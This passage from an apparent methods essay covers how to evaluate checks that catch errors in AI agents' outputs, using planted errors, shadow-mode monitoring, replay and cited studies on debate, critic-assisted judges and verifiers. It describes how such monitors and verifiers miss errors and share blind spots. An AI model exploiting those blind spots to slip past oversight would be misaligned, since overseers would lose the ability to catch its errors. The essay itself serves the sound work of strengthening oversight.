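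If that is right, the defects a check introduces would also do more harm to weaker users. However, each model chose its own skills and worked in its own harness, so the three didn't receive the same inputs. Claude opened a skill in only 16% of its runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen, so it may have avoided bad advice mainly by reading less of it. The losses are also small, since two points is about five of Kimi's 252 runs. Giving all three models the same five skills for each task would test the claim better.

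Chalef and colleagues compared a weak and a strong prompt for Qwen3-8B on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Both prompts contained one worked example. The weak prompt used the same example for every task, so a model that had to heat an object might be shown only how to move one. The strong prompt used an example that matched the type of task. Adding skills raised the success rate from 42.8% to 75.4% with the weak prompt and from 74.6% to 82.8% with the strong one.

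Skills therefore added 32.6 points to the weak version and 8.2 to the strong one. They also removed a larger share of the weak version's failures (57% versus 32%), so the weak version gained more by either measure. This is probably because a matching example already contained much of what the skills taught. An output check would similarly add less for a user who has a second source for the same fact. The analogy is limited, though, because skills supply new instructions while a check corrects existing text. The authors were also testing their own company's product.

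In another of their benchmarks, the gain shrank in points when the model reasoned more, but hardly changed as a share of failures. GPT-6 Luna used code to operate simulated apps at either a low or the maximum reasoning setting. Skills raised its success rate by 18.8 points at the low setting and 5.2 at the maximum, but removed about 60% of the failures at both. In a third benchmark, based on office work, skills raised the same model's success rate by 10.2 points at the low setting and 9.1 at the maximum. This benchmark was a poor test of how ability changes the gain, because more reasoning raised the model's success rate without skills by only 5.6 points. These comparisons used the same frozen skills at every setting, but the agents with skills also had a longer prompt and an extra tool.

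### Critics and judges of different ability

Research on AI oversight examines how a person or a weak model can judge a stronger model's work. Some experiments give the judge a critic that points out possible errors, much like an alerting check.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained models to criticise code, and these critics caught more bugs than unaided people did. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) says that the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, and that people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone. Other early experiments compared debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers, with a single adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that judges in these experiments were less accurate with the single adviser. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025),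 one of these studies also found that judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) varied the judge more directly, keeping the same pair of AI advisers and changing the model that judged them. It compared debate with a format in which the advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the new format than with debate, while stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The best kind of help may therefore depend on who receives it, which an average over all the judges would have hidden. This result comes from only one pair of advisers, because the judges did not differ significantly in ability with the other pair.

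A critic helps some weak judges but not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of stronger debaters and weaker judges on code and logic problems. Debate worked better than a single adviser in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's claims. In the other two, debate had no effect, and the judges verified claims far less often once a critic took part. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. These results mean that an evaluator of an alerting check should record whether users investigate the warnings as well as whether their final answers improve.

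All the judges in that experiment were models, which may be poor substitutes for human users. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both humans and models on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, up from 41.3% before it, though some of that gain could come from thinking about the question again. Weaker models in the same role did not correct their judgments. A team that used one in place of its human users could therefore find no benefit from a check that would have helped those users.

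## Planting known errors to test the check

When an agent corrects nearly every defect, an evaluator has few failures to count. The evaluator can get more by planting errors in correct outputs. The evaluator then knows which outputs are wrong and what the correct versions are, and doesn't have to wait for the generator to make a mistake.

### Four versions of the same output

A fifth of the descriptions in the tool library already contain a defect, so the evaluator should start with descriptions that people have checked against the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test without this step. Its scoring program counted every finding that matched no planted error as a false alarm, even if the model reviewer had found a real mistake in the original text.

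The agent then does each task with four versions of the description:

- a clean one
- one with a planted error and the check off
- one with the same error and the check on
- one in which the evaluator has corrected the error perfectly, delivered by the same route as the check's own rewrites

The table gives the expected differences in failure rate for the agent that recovers from 95% of defects and always succeeds when the description is sound.

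| Comparison | What the difference measures | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error without the check, and clean output | Harm that the errors do to this agent | 5 points |
| Planted error without the check, and with it | Benefit of the check per planted error | 3.6 points |
| Planted error with the check, and perfect correction | Benefit that a flawless check would add | 1.4 points |
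| Perfect correction, and clean output | Side effects of planting or delivery | 0 points |

If the last difference isn't zero, the agent may be reading an old copy of the description, or the corrected text may be confusing it.

None of the four versions measures how often the check spoils a sound description. That can be measured by running sound descriptions through the check, reading the rewrites and counting the bad ones. This is much easier than using task results. The check in the example spoils 0.5% of sound descriptions and the agent recovers from 95% of those, so spoiled descriptions would cause only one task in 4,000 to fail.

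With a defect in every task, the check cuts the agent's failure rate from 5% to 1.4%. Detecting the check's effect takes about 371 tasks per arm, compared with about 2,060 at the natural defect rate. Either trial should produce around 20 failures without the check, but planting defects produces them in far fewer tasks. Even with four arms, the planted trial needs 1,484 runs in total, compared with 4,120 for the two-arm ordinary trial.

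These numbers are again for independent tasks, so each task needs its own planted error. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a planted-defect result in AI code review disappeared after a correction for clustering.

### A positive control

Researchers include a positive control, a treatment they already know works, to find out whether their experiment can detect an effect. In the trial above, the perfect correction is the positive control. If the agent does no better with corrected descriptions than with defective ones, the trial could not have shown a benefit from any check.

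Clinical researchers call this ability assay sensitivity. The FDA guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines it as a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from one that works less well or not at all. A trial that finds a difference has demonstrated assay sensitivity. If a trial meant to show a difference finds none, it generally provides no such direct evidence, because the treatment may have failed or the trial may have been unable to detect its effect. The guideline therefore notes the advantage of including both a placebo and a drug known to work.

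The guideline also lists conditions, such as depression and anxiety, in which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo. In most of these conditions, many patients improve on the placebo or the drug's effect is small. An output check is similarly hard to test when an agent repairs most defects by itself.

A positive control can also mislead. In *Considerations for Using Positive Controls in Phase 2 Clinical Trials*, Mallinckrodt, Detke and colleagues (2010) simulated trials in which both a new drug and a known one worked, with about 80% power to detect each. The trials missed the new drug's effect 18% of the time. In more than half of those cases, the known drug beat the placebo, which would have encouraged researchers to abandon an effective new drug. Mallinckrodt and colleagues recommend giving the positive control at least 80% power, preferably 90%, because an unreliable control can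 do more harm than good.

In the tool library, a trial with 371 tasks per arm would almost always detect the perfect correction's 5-point effect but would miss the check's 3.6-point effect about one time in five. A successful positive control therefore shows only that the trial can detect effects about as large as the control's. To test whether the trial can detect smaller effects, the evaluator could correct a random half of the planted errors. The expected gain would then be 2.5 points, which would take about 900 tasks per arm to detect.

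### Wrong arguments in tool calls

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, made the first comparison in the table, between clean and defective runs without a check. Agents answered requests using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In the defective runs, the software intercepted the agent's first tool call and changed one argument to a wrong value that a format validator would accept, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent had written the correct value, so it could notice the error only from the result.

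Gurram paired each defective run with a clean run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the defective runs. In 376 of the pairs, the agent made at least one call in the defective run and none failed validation. In those pairs, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

The pairs also give a rough recovery rate. In the group of 376, the agents solved 277 tasks in the clean run and failed 186 of those in the run with the wrong argument, so they still solved about a third. In another 18 pairs, the agent failed only the clean run, which suggests that some of the 186 failures were also due to chance. Gurram also selected this group by what happened after the error, so it may not represent the other pairs.

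The wrong argument raised the error rate by only 0.6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.9 points for GPT-4o mini. But Gemini ran no tool in 165 of its 175 defective runs, and GPT-4o mini ran none in 95 of its 175, so the wrong argument could not have done harm in those runs. An evaluator should therefore confirm in the logs that each planted error reached the agent before interpreting a small effect as recovery.

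Gurram's planted errors also exposed two bad outcome measures. The main results come from a program that compared the agent's calls and answers with the correct tool results. On the same pairs, a panel of three model judges found that errors increased by only 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The judges compared the answers with references such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which contain no temperature to check. By a word-matching score, the wrong arguments even appeared to help. An evaluator using either measure would have found almost nothing for a check to fix.

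The rates themselves should not be applied to current agents. All seven models are old, and the software that ran them didn't show them the format of the tools' arguments. It also ended a run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the model had just requested a tool.

### Choosing the errors

Planted errors can't show how agents differ if every agent corrects them or none does. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten per paper. When models reviewed the papers, the first set of errors proved too basic for the benchmark to be useful. Making errors harder to catch often meant deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure.

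An evaluator can plant errors of different severity. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the researchers made subtle, clear and blatant errors of four types, including mathematics and citations. They spread these twelve errors over three copies of each paper, so that no copy contained an unrealistic number of mistakes, and kept a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms. The severity labels are comparable only within a type, so a subtle citation error may be harder or easier to find than a subtle mathematical one.

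For the tool library, severity should mean how much an error harms the task. A description that leaves out one rarely used file format is wrong, but it may not affect any task in the trial.

The trial should also vary how visible the errors are, including both errors that produce an error message and silent ones, because agents notice the two kinds at very different rates. The evaluator can confirm which kind each error is by making the call that the description recommends. Among silent errors, small changes are harder to spot than large ones. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used a program to replace numbers in mathematical solutions with slightly wrong ones, for example by swapping two digits or adding one.

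The third choice is how much evidence against the error to leave in place. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes defects planted in the written specification that a coding agent had to implement. The researchers also edited any nearby explanations that would have revealed the defects, so the agent could find them only from its knowledge of physics or from a conflict with another part of the specification. For the tool library, an evaluator might plant the false claim about cloud files twice, once leaving the separate guide correct and once changing the guide to match.

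Each planted error also needs a harmless edit for comparison. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), one planted error was a claim about an action the agent had never taken, and its control was a claim about an action the agent had completed. *EngTrace* (2025) similarly credits a model judge with catching a planted error only if the judge flags the altered step but not the original step, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

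The planted text must not contain anything that shows it was planted, either. *We Fixed the Scorer First* gave its fabricated claims labels beginning with "SEED", which a model could recognise. The paper repeated the test with neutral labels and got the same result, but it needed that second test to rule out an effect from the labels.

### Evidence that an agent could have seen

An agent may not see evidence in time, even when it is left in place. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that serve customers of a simulated airline or shop. In one type of fault, the agent asks a tool to change a flight booking, and the tool reports success but leaves the booking unchanged. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again.

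For each of their 120 cases, He and colleagues first showed that a permitted series of steps would reveal the error before the agent used the false fact. They then recorded when the evidence appeared in each run and when the agent first used the false fact, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had changed. They tested an agent with an error only if it had already solved the same task without one.

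In the main analysis of the booking fault, agents accepted the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101, the agent saw the unchanged booking before using the false fact. In another 27 it saw the booking only afterwards, and in the remaining 57 it never did. An evaluator who knew only that the evidence was available might conclude that agents had ignored it in all 101 runs, when they had done so in at most 17.

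| Agent | Saw the evidence before using the fact | Saw it afterwards | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted the false report in all 30 runs, but it never reread the booking, so these runs don't show whether it could have used the evidence. DeepSeek Flash usually saw the evidence in time, but the published counts imply that it still accepted the false report in at least 13 of the 25 runs in which it did. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the false report in only one of 29.

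Both DeepSeek models have a low recovery rate on this fault, and a check that corrected the tool's report would help both. An alerting check that warned the model to read the booking again might be enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It would probably do less for DeepSeek Flash, which often had the evidence and didn't act on it.

The five agents accepted the false report in every run where they did not see the evidence in time, and in 17 of the 57 runs where they did. The agents chose whether to look, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the booking again. The number of runs in which agents saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number in which they accepted the false report rose from 76 to all 115. An agent's recovery rate can therefore depend on a small detail of the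 interface.

A different planted error is better evidence that the agents can't catch errors themselves. The tool reported a return flight dated before the outbound one, so the message containing the error also contained the evidence of it. The agents used the wrong date in all 149 runs.

The evaluator also has to decide when a late recovery counts. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the unchanged booking too late, it had stopped claiming by the end that the flight had changed. But it had already relied on the false report, perhaps by giving the customer wrong information. This may count as recovery if the task requires only a correct final answer, but not if the customer might act on that information.

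### From planted errors to the natural defect rate

The 3.6-point drop from 5% to 1.4% is the check's effect when every task description has a defect. In normal use, only a fifth of the descriptions do, so the expected gain is 0.20 × 3.6 = 0.72 points. Subtracting the 0.02 points lost to spoiled descriptions gives the 0.7 points calculated earlier.

This simple conversion works only if the planted errors have the same mix of types as the natural ones. Otherwise, the evaluator has to weight each type separately:

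effect at the natural rate = Σ eₖ·gₖ − (1 − e)·l

Here eₖ is the share of natural outputs with a defect of type k, gₖ is the gain per planted error of that type, and l is the loss per sound output. The sum Σ is over all types.

Suppose 18% of descriptions have a wrong parameter name and 2% make a false claim about what the tool searches. The agent recovers from all the wrong names but only half of the false claims, so its average recovery rate is 95%. The check repairs 72% of each type.

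| Type of error | Natural share of descriptions | Gain per planted error | Contribution to the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter name | 18% | 0 points | 0 points |
| False claim about the search | 2% | 36 points | 0.72 points |

An evaluator who planted equal numbers of both types of error would measure an average gain of 18 points. Multiplying that by the total defect rate of 20% would predict a gain of 3.6 points in normal use, which is five times the actual gain.

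The evaluator can plant enough false claims to measure the 36 points precisely, but people have to inspect natural output to estimate the 2%. If they find four false claims in a random sample of 200 descriptions, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%, so the check's contribution could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8 points. A rare type of error can account for most of a check's value, so this inspection often deserves more effort than the planting.

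### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Sometimes there are no natural errors on which to compare checks. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small software services and its own tests for them. The same model then wrote independent tests without seeing the first conversation. All 15 programs were correct, so Sion and April compared the two sets of tests on 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services.

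One fault involved the key that a program attaches to a payment request so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification tied this key to the user, but the faulty version tied it to the login session, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. The builder's program handled this correctly, but the builder's tests never covered it. Over five runs with this fault and a similar one, the builder's tests caught none of the ten cases, while the independent tests caught six.

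Overall, the independent tests caught 95.4% of the seeded faults and the builder's tests caught 85.1%. Both sets detected 34 of the 46 faults at the same rate, so most of the faults couldn't show a difference between them. In one service, both sets caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. Tests written by GPT-5.5, a model from another company, caught no more than the builder's, but since it was the only such model tested, the result could reflect its ability rather than its origin.

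Independent tests may have a real advantage, but they prevented no failures here because the builder made no errors. Weighting the results by the observed rate of natural faults would therefore give a benefit of zero. But fifteen correct programs, even if they were independent, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

The correct reference versions also exposed a problem in the experiment. Sion and April's software ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. These were 282 of the 323 independent tests that had seemed invalid. If the experiment had included only faulty programs, these tests would have appeared to detect the faults.

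A system's natural errors may not be the kind an evaluator would think to plant. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a system that answers questions by querying databases and withholds answers it rates as unreliable. They planted errors in correct answers to test whether each check catches the kind of failure it targets. They also tested the system's confidence score on its own answers to 1,534 benchmark questions. The score separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with a right answer scoring higher than a wrong one about 62% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. The system also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. These figures are provisional because a model labeled which answers were correct, and nobody has fully audited its labels.

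The planted errors matched the faults that the checks' designers had anticipated, such as a number that appears in no database result. But Venkat and Anjali explain that in the most serious natural errors, the model writes a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked, and all the numbers match the database. In the tool library, someone who knows that the check makes a sample call could plant mostly wrong parameter names and get an excellent result.

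The tools that score an experiment can have the same weakness. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) reports that model judges recognised 3,362 of 3,384 planted findings and wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 sham ones. The study uses these rates to correct the results for real reviews. This correction assumes that the judges are equally accurate on findings that reviewers write in their own words.

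One way to test whether planted errors resemble natural ones is to collect natural errors and count how many the planting method also produces. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this with 100 solutions in which a model had made calculation errors, and the synthetic errors covered nearly all of them. Training on the synthetic errors still failed to teach models to correct themselves. Planted errors can therefore closely match natural ones without having the same effect on a model.

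An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting real mistakes. People can inspect a random sample of generated descriptions, and the evaluator can reuse the defective ones in many tasks, with the corrected text as the clean version. The trial then has both a high defect rate and natural errors. It still leaves out defects that the inspectors missed, which the agent may also be unlikely to notice.

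## Recording who would have caught each error

A full factorial experiment, which gives several kinds of user several versions of every output, may cost more than a team can spend. A cheaper method is to record which errors in ordinary work the check catches and which ones the agent recovers from, then measure how much the two lists overlap. According to Xu, a planted error shows whether a check can react to a fault, while ordinary outputs show whether its flags separate good results from bad ones.

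### Running the check silently

In silent operation, also known as shadow mode, the check inspects every output and the system logs the verdict, but the agent receives only the original output. The agent's work shows what happens without the check, and the log shows what the check would have flagged. If the check normally repairs outputs, the system should save the rewrites too.

Running a check silently is also a cautious way to introduce it. *Maat* (2026), which describes checks on handovers between AI agents, recommends starting in a mode that records findings without stopping the workflow. The team can then see what the check would have blocked and adjust it.

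In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) did this with a check that looks for plausible but made-up content in the output of a continuously running agent system. The first silent run exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed before the check could alert anyone. The check then flagged nothing in 26 more silent days or 12 live days. Because there were no flags, Wu reports the check's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) as undefined, following rules set in advance. The system may have made no errors of this kind, or it may have made some that the check missed. In offline tests, the check had caught all six known failures but none of four unfamiliar ones.

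When a team runs a check silently, it still delivers the outputs that the check flags. This is acceptable when an error means the agent has to make one more call, but not when it could harm someone. Where harm is possible, the team can use copies of past tasks instead.

### Sorting the defects

Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks with the tool library, one for each description, while the check runs silently. People then compare every description with the code and find the 200 defects. As in the earlier example with unequal recovery rates, the agent recovers from 95% of the defects that the check catches and 20% of those it misses.

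| | Agent recovers | Agent doesn't recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check catches | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Check misses | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The check catches 80% of the defects and the agent handles 80%, but these are mostly the same ones. Only eight defects trigger the check and also get past the agent, so the check could save at most eight tasks. If the check's misses were unrelated to the agent's, that number would be 32. The system repairs 90% of what the check catches, which lowers the expected saving to about seven tasks.

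The 32 defects that neither the check nor the downstream user caught are a better target for improvement. A new check that caught and repaired half of them would save 16 tasks, twice as many as the current check could save even with perfect repairs.

Eight is a small count, and chance could easily have made it four or 14, so a team should collect more tasks before basing any decision on it. The team also needs to record false alarms, which the table leaves out, because a check that flagged every description would score 40 unique catches.

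### Finding the defects that both missed

The table works only if somebody identifies the defects without relying on the check or the agent. Otherwise, the team wouldn't count the 32 defects that both missed. In a benchmark, the task's own tests reveal many of these defects. Everyday work often has no such tests, so a defect that both missed can look like a success.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how misleading a check's own figures can be. In the system studied, a cheap model answers each question and a second model, the verifier, decides whether to accept the answer or get one from a stronger model. The questions were maths problems with known answers hidden from the verifier. Over several rounds, the researchers retrained the cheap model on the stronger model's replacements for rejected answers.

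Judging by the verifier, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong throughout the run. Comparison with the known answers showed that the true share ranged from 14% to 32%, and that retraining had made the cheap model worse. This was a single training run, so another might turn out differently, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A team that relied on the verifier to identify wrong answers would have missed most of the errors.

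Relying on users' reports has a similar problem. In an earlier study of the same agent system, Wu reported that a person reading the product as a user had found about 70% of its silent failures, while automated tests had caught almost none. The failures that person found would count as caught only by the consumer. But the study could include only failures that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many escaped everyone.

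Inspecting all 1,000 descriptions takes a lot of work, but a random sample of those the check passed can supply most of the missing information. The check flags 160 defective descriptions and 40 sound ones, which leaves 800. Forty of these have a defect, so a sample of 200 should contain about ten defective descriptions, and the agent will have failed to recover from about eight of them. The inspectors shouldn't know whether the check flagged a description or how the agent's task ended, because they might search harder for a fault if they know something went wrong.

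### Replaying the same cases

Silent operation shows which defects only the check catches, but not what would happen if the system acted on them. The rewrite could be wrong, or the correction could get lost before the agent reads it. A silent check also never uses the mechanism that delivers corrections, so it can't show whether that mechanism works at all. During development, Wu switched one integration from silent to active operation and later found that it did nothing.

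In tasks with several steps, an active check can also change the agent's later steps. After a correction, the agent may meet errors that the silent run never reached, or avoid some that the silent run met. *Maat* makes the same point about compute, since a check saves later model calls only if it stops the workflow instead of just recording the defect.

The team can measure the effect of acting on the check's flags by saving each task and running it again with the check active. It only has to rerun the 200 tasks with flagged descriptions. The other 800 descriptions reach the agent unchanged whether the check is on or off, so their results should differ only by chance, provided the agent doesn't know about the check.

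In the original run, the agent fails eight of the 200 flagged tasks. In the replay, the system leaves 16 of the caught defects unrepaired and introduces errors into four sound descriptions. The agent recovers from 95% of those 20, so it should fail about one task. The check prevents seven failures per 1,000 tasks, the same 0.7 points as before, and the team needs 1,200 runs instead of the 2,000 for a complete comparison.

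Replaying only the eight tasks that failed would overstate the check's benefit. If the agent recovers from any caught defect 95% of the time and fails at random the other 5%, it would pass about 7.6 of those eight on a second attempt without any help. The team would then wrongly attribute those passes to the check. Replaying all the flagged tasks avoids this because the team hasn't selected them by their result.

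*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of controlled replay with agents that use MCP tools. The tool runs the agent once and saves every tool response. It then repeats the task with one response changed, for example to a timeout or an out-of-date figure, and returns the saved response whenever the agent makes a matching call. In a third run, the developer adds a possible fix and repeats the same fault. The tool reports the fix as confirmed if every test that failed in the second run now passes.

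The saved responses apply only while the agent makes the same calls. Once it does something new, its calls go to the real tools, so later differences may come from the outside world rather than the fix. Mazumder and Lia recommend using read-only or isolated tools because the first run carries out real actions.

Their results with Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest agent they tested, show how a replay can make a fix look better than it is. With retries for failed calls, the agent passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three. However, the fault affected only one call, so the retry received the correct saved response. A tool that stayed offline would have timed out again. With out-of-date data, the agent passed three or four of ten scenarios whatever fix they added, since no error triggered a retry.

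An agent may behave differently even when it receives the same tool responses. Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios and got the same result each time. But without any fix, Llama passed five of the ten permission-error scenarios in one experiment and three in another. A team should therefore also replay some tasks with nothing changed.

To use the method for the tool library, the team would replay the run with the faulty description, changing only that description. Even a good result would apply only to that error in that task. Mazumder and Lia give the same warning about their own confirmed fixes.

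### When an alert has value

An alerting check can't help with all eight of the defects that only it catches. Under the alerting formula, it helps only when the agent hadn't noticed the defect and can repair it once warned. To count these cases, the team has to test detection and repair on the same failures.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, did this with programs written by AI agents. An agent writes a program, improves it over several rounds, and then leaves it to do a task alone. Some of the programs contain checks that the agent wrote to detect when its assumptions no longer hold. The agent returns to repair the program only if a check raises an alarm, because otherwise nobody notices the problem.

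The tasks came from two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), a survival game (Craftax), a simulated online service that needs more or fewer servers as traffic changes, and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report. Cao and colleagues changed something in each environment that the programs might rely on. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance, as measured by an evaluator independent of both the checks and the agent.

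For each failure, they recorded whether the program's checks had raised an alarm in at least half of the runs. To measure repair, they called the agent back even if there had been no alarm, and didn't tell it what had changed. The failure counted as repaired if the revised program got back above the halfway mark.

The table shows the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's checks | Missed, but repaired when called |
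|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 48% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | not reported |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 64% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | 89% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the share of all failures that a better alert could have prevented. In the online service and AppWorld, Codex repaired every failure its checks had missed. The 48% for Seaquest comes from a separate set of 61 failures. In Seaquest, a bare alert helped Codex about as much as a report on what had gone wrong.

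These percentages are less certain than you would expect from the number of failures. Three changes caused 102 of the 107 failures in Cao and colleagues' Seaquest repair test, which also included programs without checks. They excluded another change because no program could complete the task under it. If they had included it and Codex could not repair the resulting failures, the share of failures missed and repaired across all the programs would have fallen from 64% to 47%. The study is a preprint and needs independent replication.

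Results from weaker models show why detecting errors isn't enough. In the online service, the share of errors missed and then repaired was 65% for Qwen3.8-27B, but 10% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 9% for gemma-4-31B, because their repairs usually failed. On AppWorld, the share was 69% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 77% for gemma-4-31B. A repair rate measured on one task may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

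Cao and colleagues then used the recorded repairs to simulate ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. They compared the programs' own checks with a general monitor that learned what normal runs look like and raised an alarm when something deviated. Without any alarm, Codex's failing programs for the online service achieved 37% of what they would have achieved if the environment had not changed. Their own checks raised this to 56%, and the general monitor raised it to 83%. With the programs' own checks, perfect repairs would have added only three percentage points.

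The general monitor raised the result from 38% to only 46% for Mistral and 47% for gemma. Perfect repairs would have added another 44 points for Mistral and 41 for gemma. These two models therefore needed help with repairs, while Codex needed better alerts.

The original instructions told the agents to write checks, but in most tasks didn't mention that an alarm would call the agent back. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check could call the agent back. In new Seaquest programs, the share of failures that Codex's checks missed fell from 69% to 6%. In AppWorld, where the original instructions already mentioned alarms, it fell from 95% to zero.

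The Seaquest programs improved because they started checking their own progress. The player has to rescue divers, and one of the changes made the divers swim away. An earlier program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After the change it never reached a diver, so the check never produced a result and the program failed without raising an alarm. All 16 new programs also checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time. Without those checks, they would have missed 70% of the failures. In AppWorld, the programs compared answers they had obtained in different ways.

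The same paragraph barely helped three other models, which still missed 84% to 100% of their AppWorld failures. Cao and colleagues report that they had wrongly predicted that Codex would also keep missing many failures.

The change in Codex means that the number of unique catches depends on the user's instructions. In Seaquest, the share of failures that only the general monitor caught was at least 68% under the original instructions and at most 6% with the added paragraph. A team should therefore try telling its agent what to watch for before adding another check.

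Catching more failures is useful only if the alarms still distinguish failures from normal runs. When Cao and colleagues asked Codex to write monitors that covered every object and number in Seaquest, the monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of normal runs.

### Shared blind spots

A check and an agent can catch mostly the same defects and still both miss many others. This overlap can mislead a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, catch a second group later, and count how many are already marked. If nearly all are, the population is probably small. Applied to the tool library, the method gives an estimate of 160 × 160 / 152, or about 168 defects. The check and the agent found 168 between them, so the estimate implies that they both missed almost none, but they both missed 32. The estimate is too low because the method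 assumes that the two catches are independent, and the check and the agent tend to miss the same defects.

One reason is that some errors are hard for anyone to find. Rajput and colleagues used the same verifier, GPT-4o mini, to judge maths answers from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters, and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. They explain that stronger models make subtler mistakes. These are shares of each model's wrong answers, so the stronger model didn't necessarily deliver more errors overall. But if the team upgrades the model that writes the tool descriptions, the remaining defects may be harder for both the check and the agent to catch, and the old catch table will no longer apply.

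A stronger verifier can accept fewer wrong answers. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected many correct answers. It rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong.

Two checks can also miss the same error because they rely on the same information. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes an example from a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. A program counted each of seven kinds of discrepancy twice, once in Python from the source files and once by querying a database built from those files. It would report success only if the two counts matched. They matched for all seven kinds, but the counts for three of them were wrong.

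The largest error was in the count of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both methods gave 932, while Rovai's best later estimate is 220. Both methods had interpreted one catalogue's status codes using the same list of "gone" codes, and counted an object as in orbit if its code wasn't on the list. For the Gemini 8 spacecraft, one catalogue ended its record when the craft docked with another vehicle, and the other recorded its landing. The program counted this as a contradiction, although both catalogues were right.

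Rovai read the catalogue's documentation and corrected the count to 261, which was also wrong. The correction treated every object that had exploded or collided as destroyed, although many were still in orbit. Rovai had since built three new checks based on what had exposed the first error. Two found nothing wrong with the correction, and the third listed the suspicious cases, but Rovai took them as confirmation.

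Asking an AI model for an independent check didn't solve the problem. Rovai showed three Claude models the faulty code, asked for a second way to calculate the number, and in some trials told them not to share code with the original. Of the 75 programs the models wrote, 72 gave the same wrong answer, 932. In 30 of the trials, the prompt included the catalogue's definitions of the status codes, and 29 of those programs still gave 932. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the error, because it stopped at status codes it couldn't classify.

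This project shows that writing the code for two checks separately isn't enough to make them independent, but it is only one project with one family of errors, so it can't show how often such checks fail. In the tool library, a check and an agent that both trust the same outdated guide will accept the same false description, even if they are built on different models. The team can list the sources that both rely on and have people compare those sources with the code.

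## Counting hidden costs and deciding whether to keep the check

An agent that repairs every defect still spends time and money on the repairs, and its success rate doesn't reflect either. Coding agents, for example, start each session by reading a file of instructions for testing a project and finding its code. If developers move a folder but leave the old path in the file, an agent may follow that path, hit an error and still finish its task.

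*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) measured the effect of three outdated instructions from real software projects: a test command, a file's location and a procedure for adding a component. Agents tried to fix 22 bugs, each with the project's instruction left outdated, corrected or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted every bug five to seven times in each condition, for a total of 732 runs.

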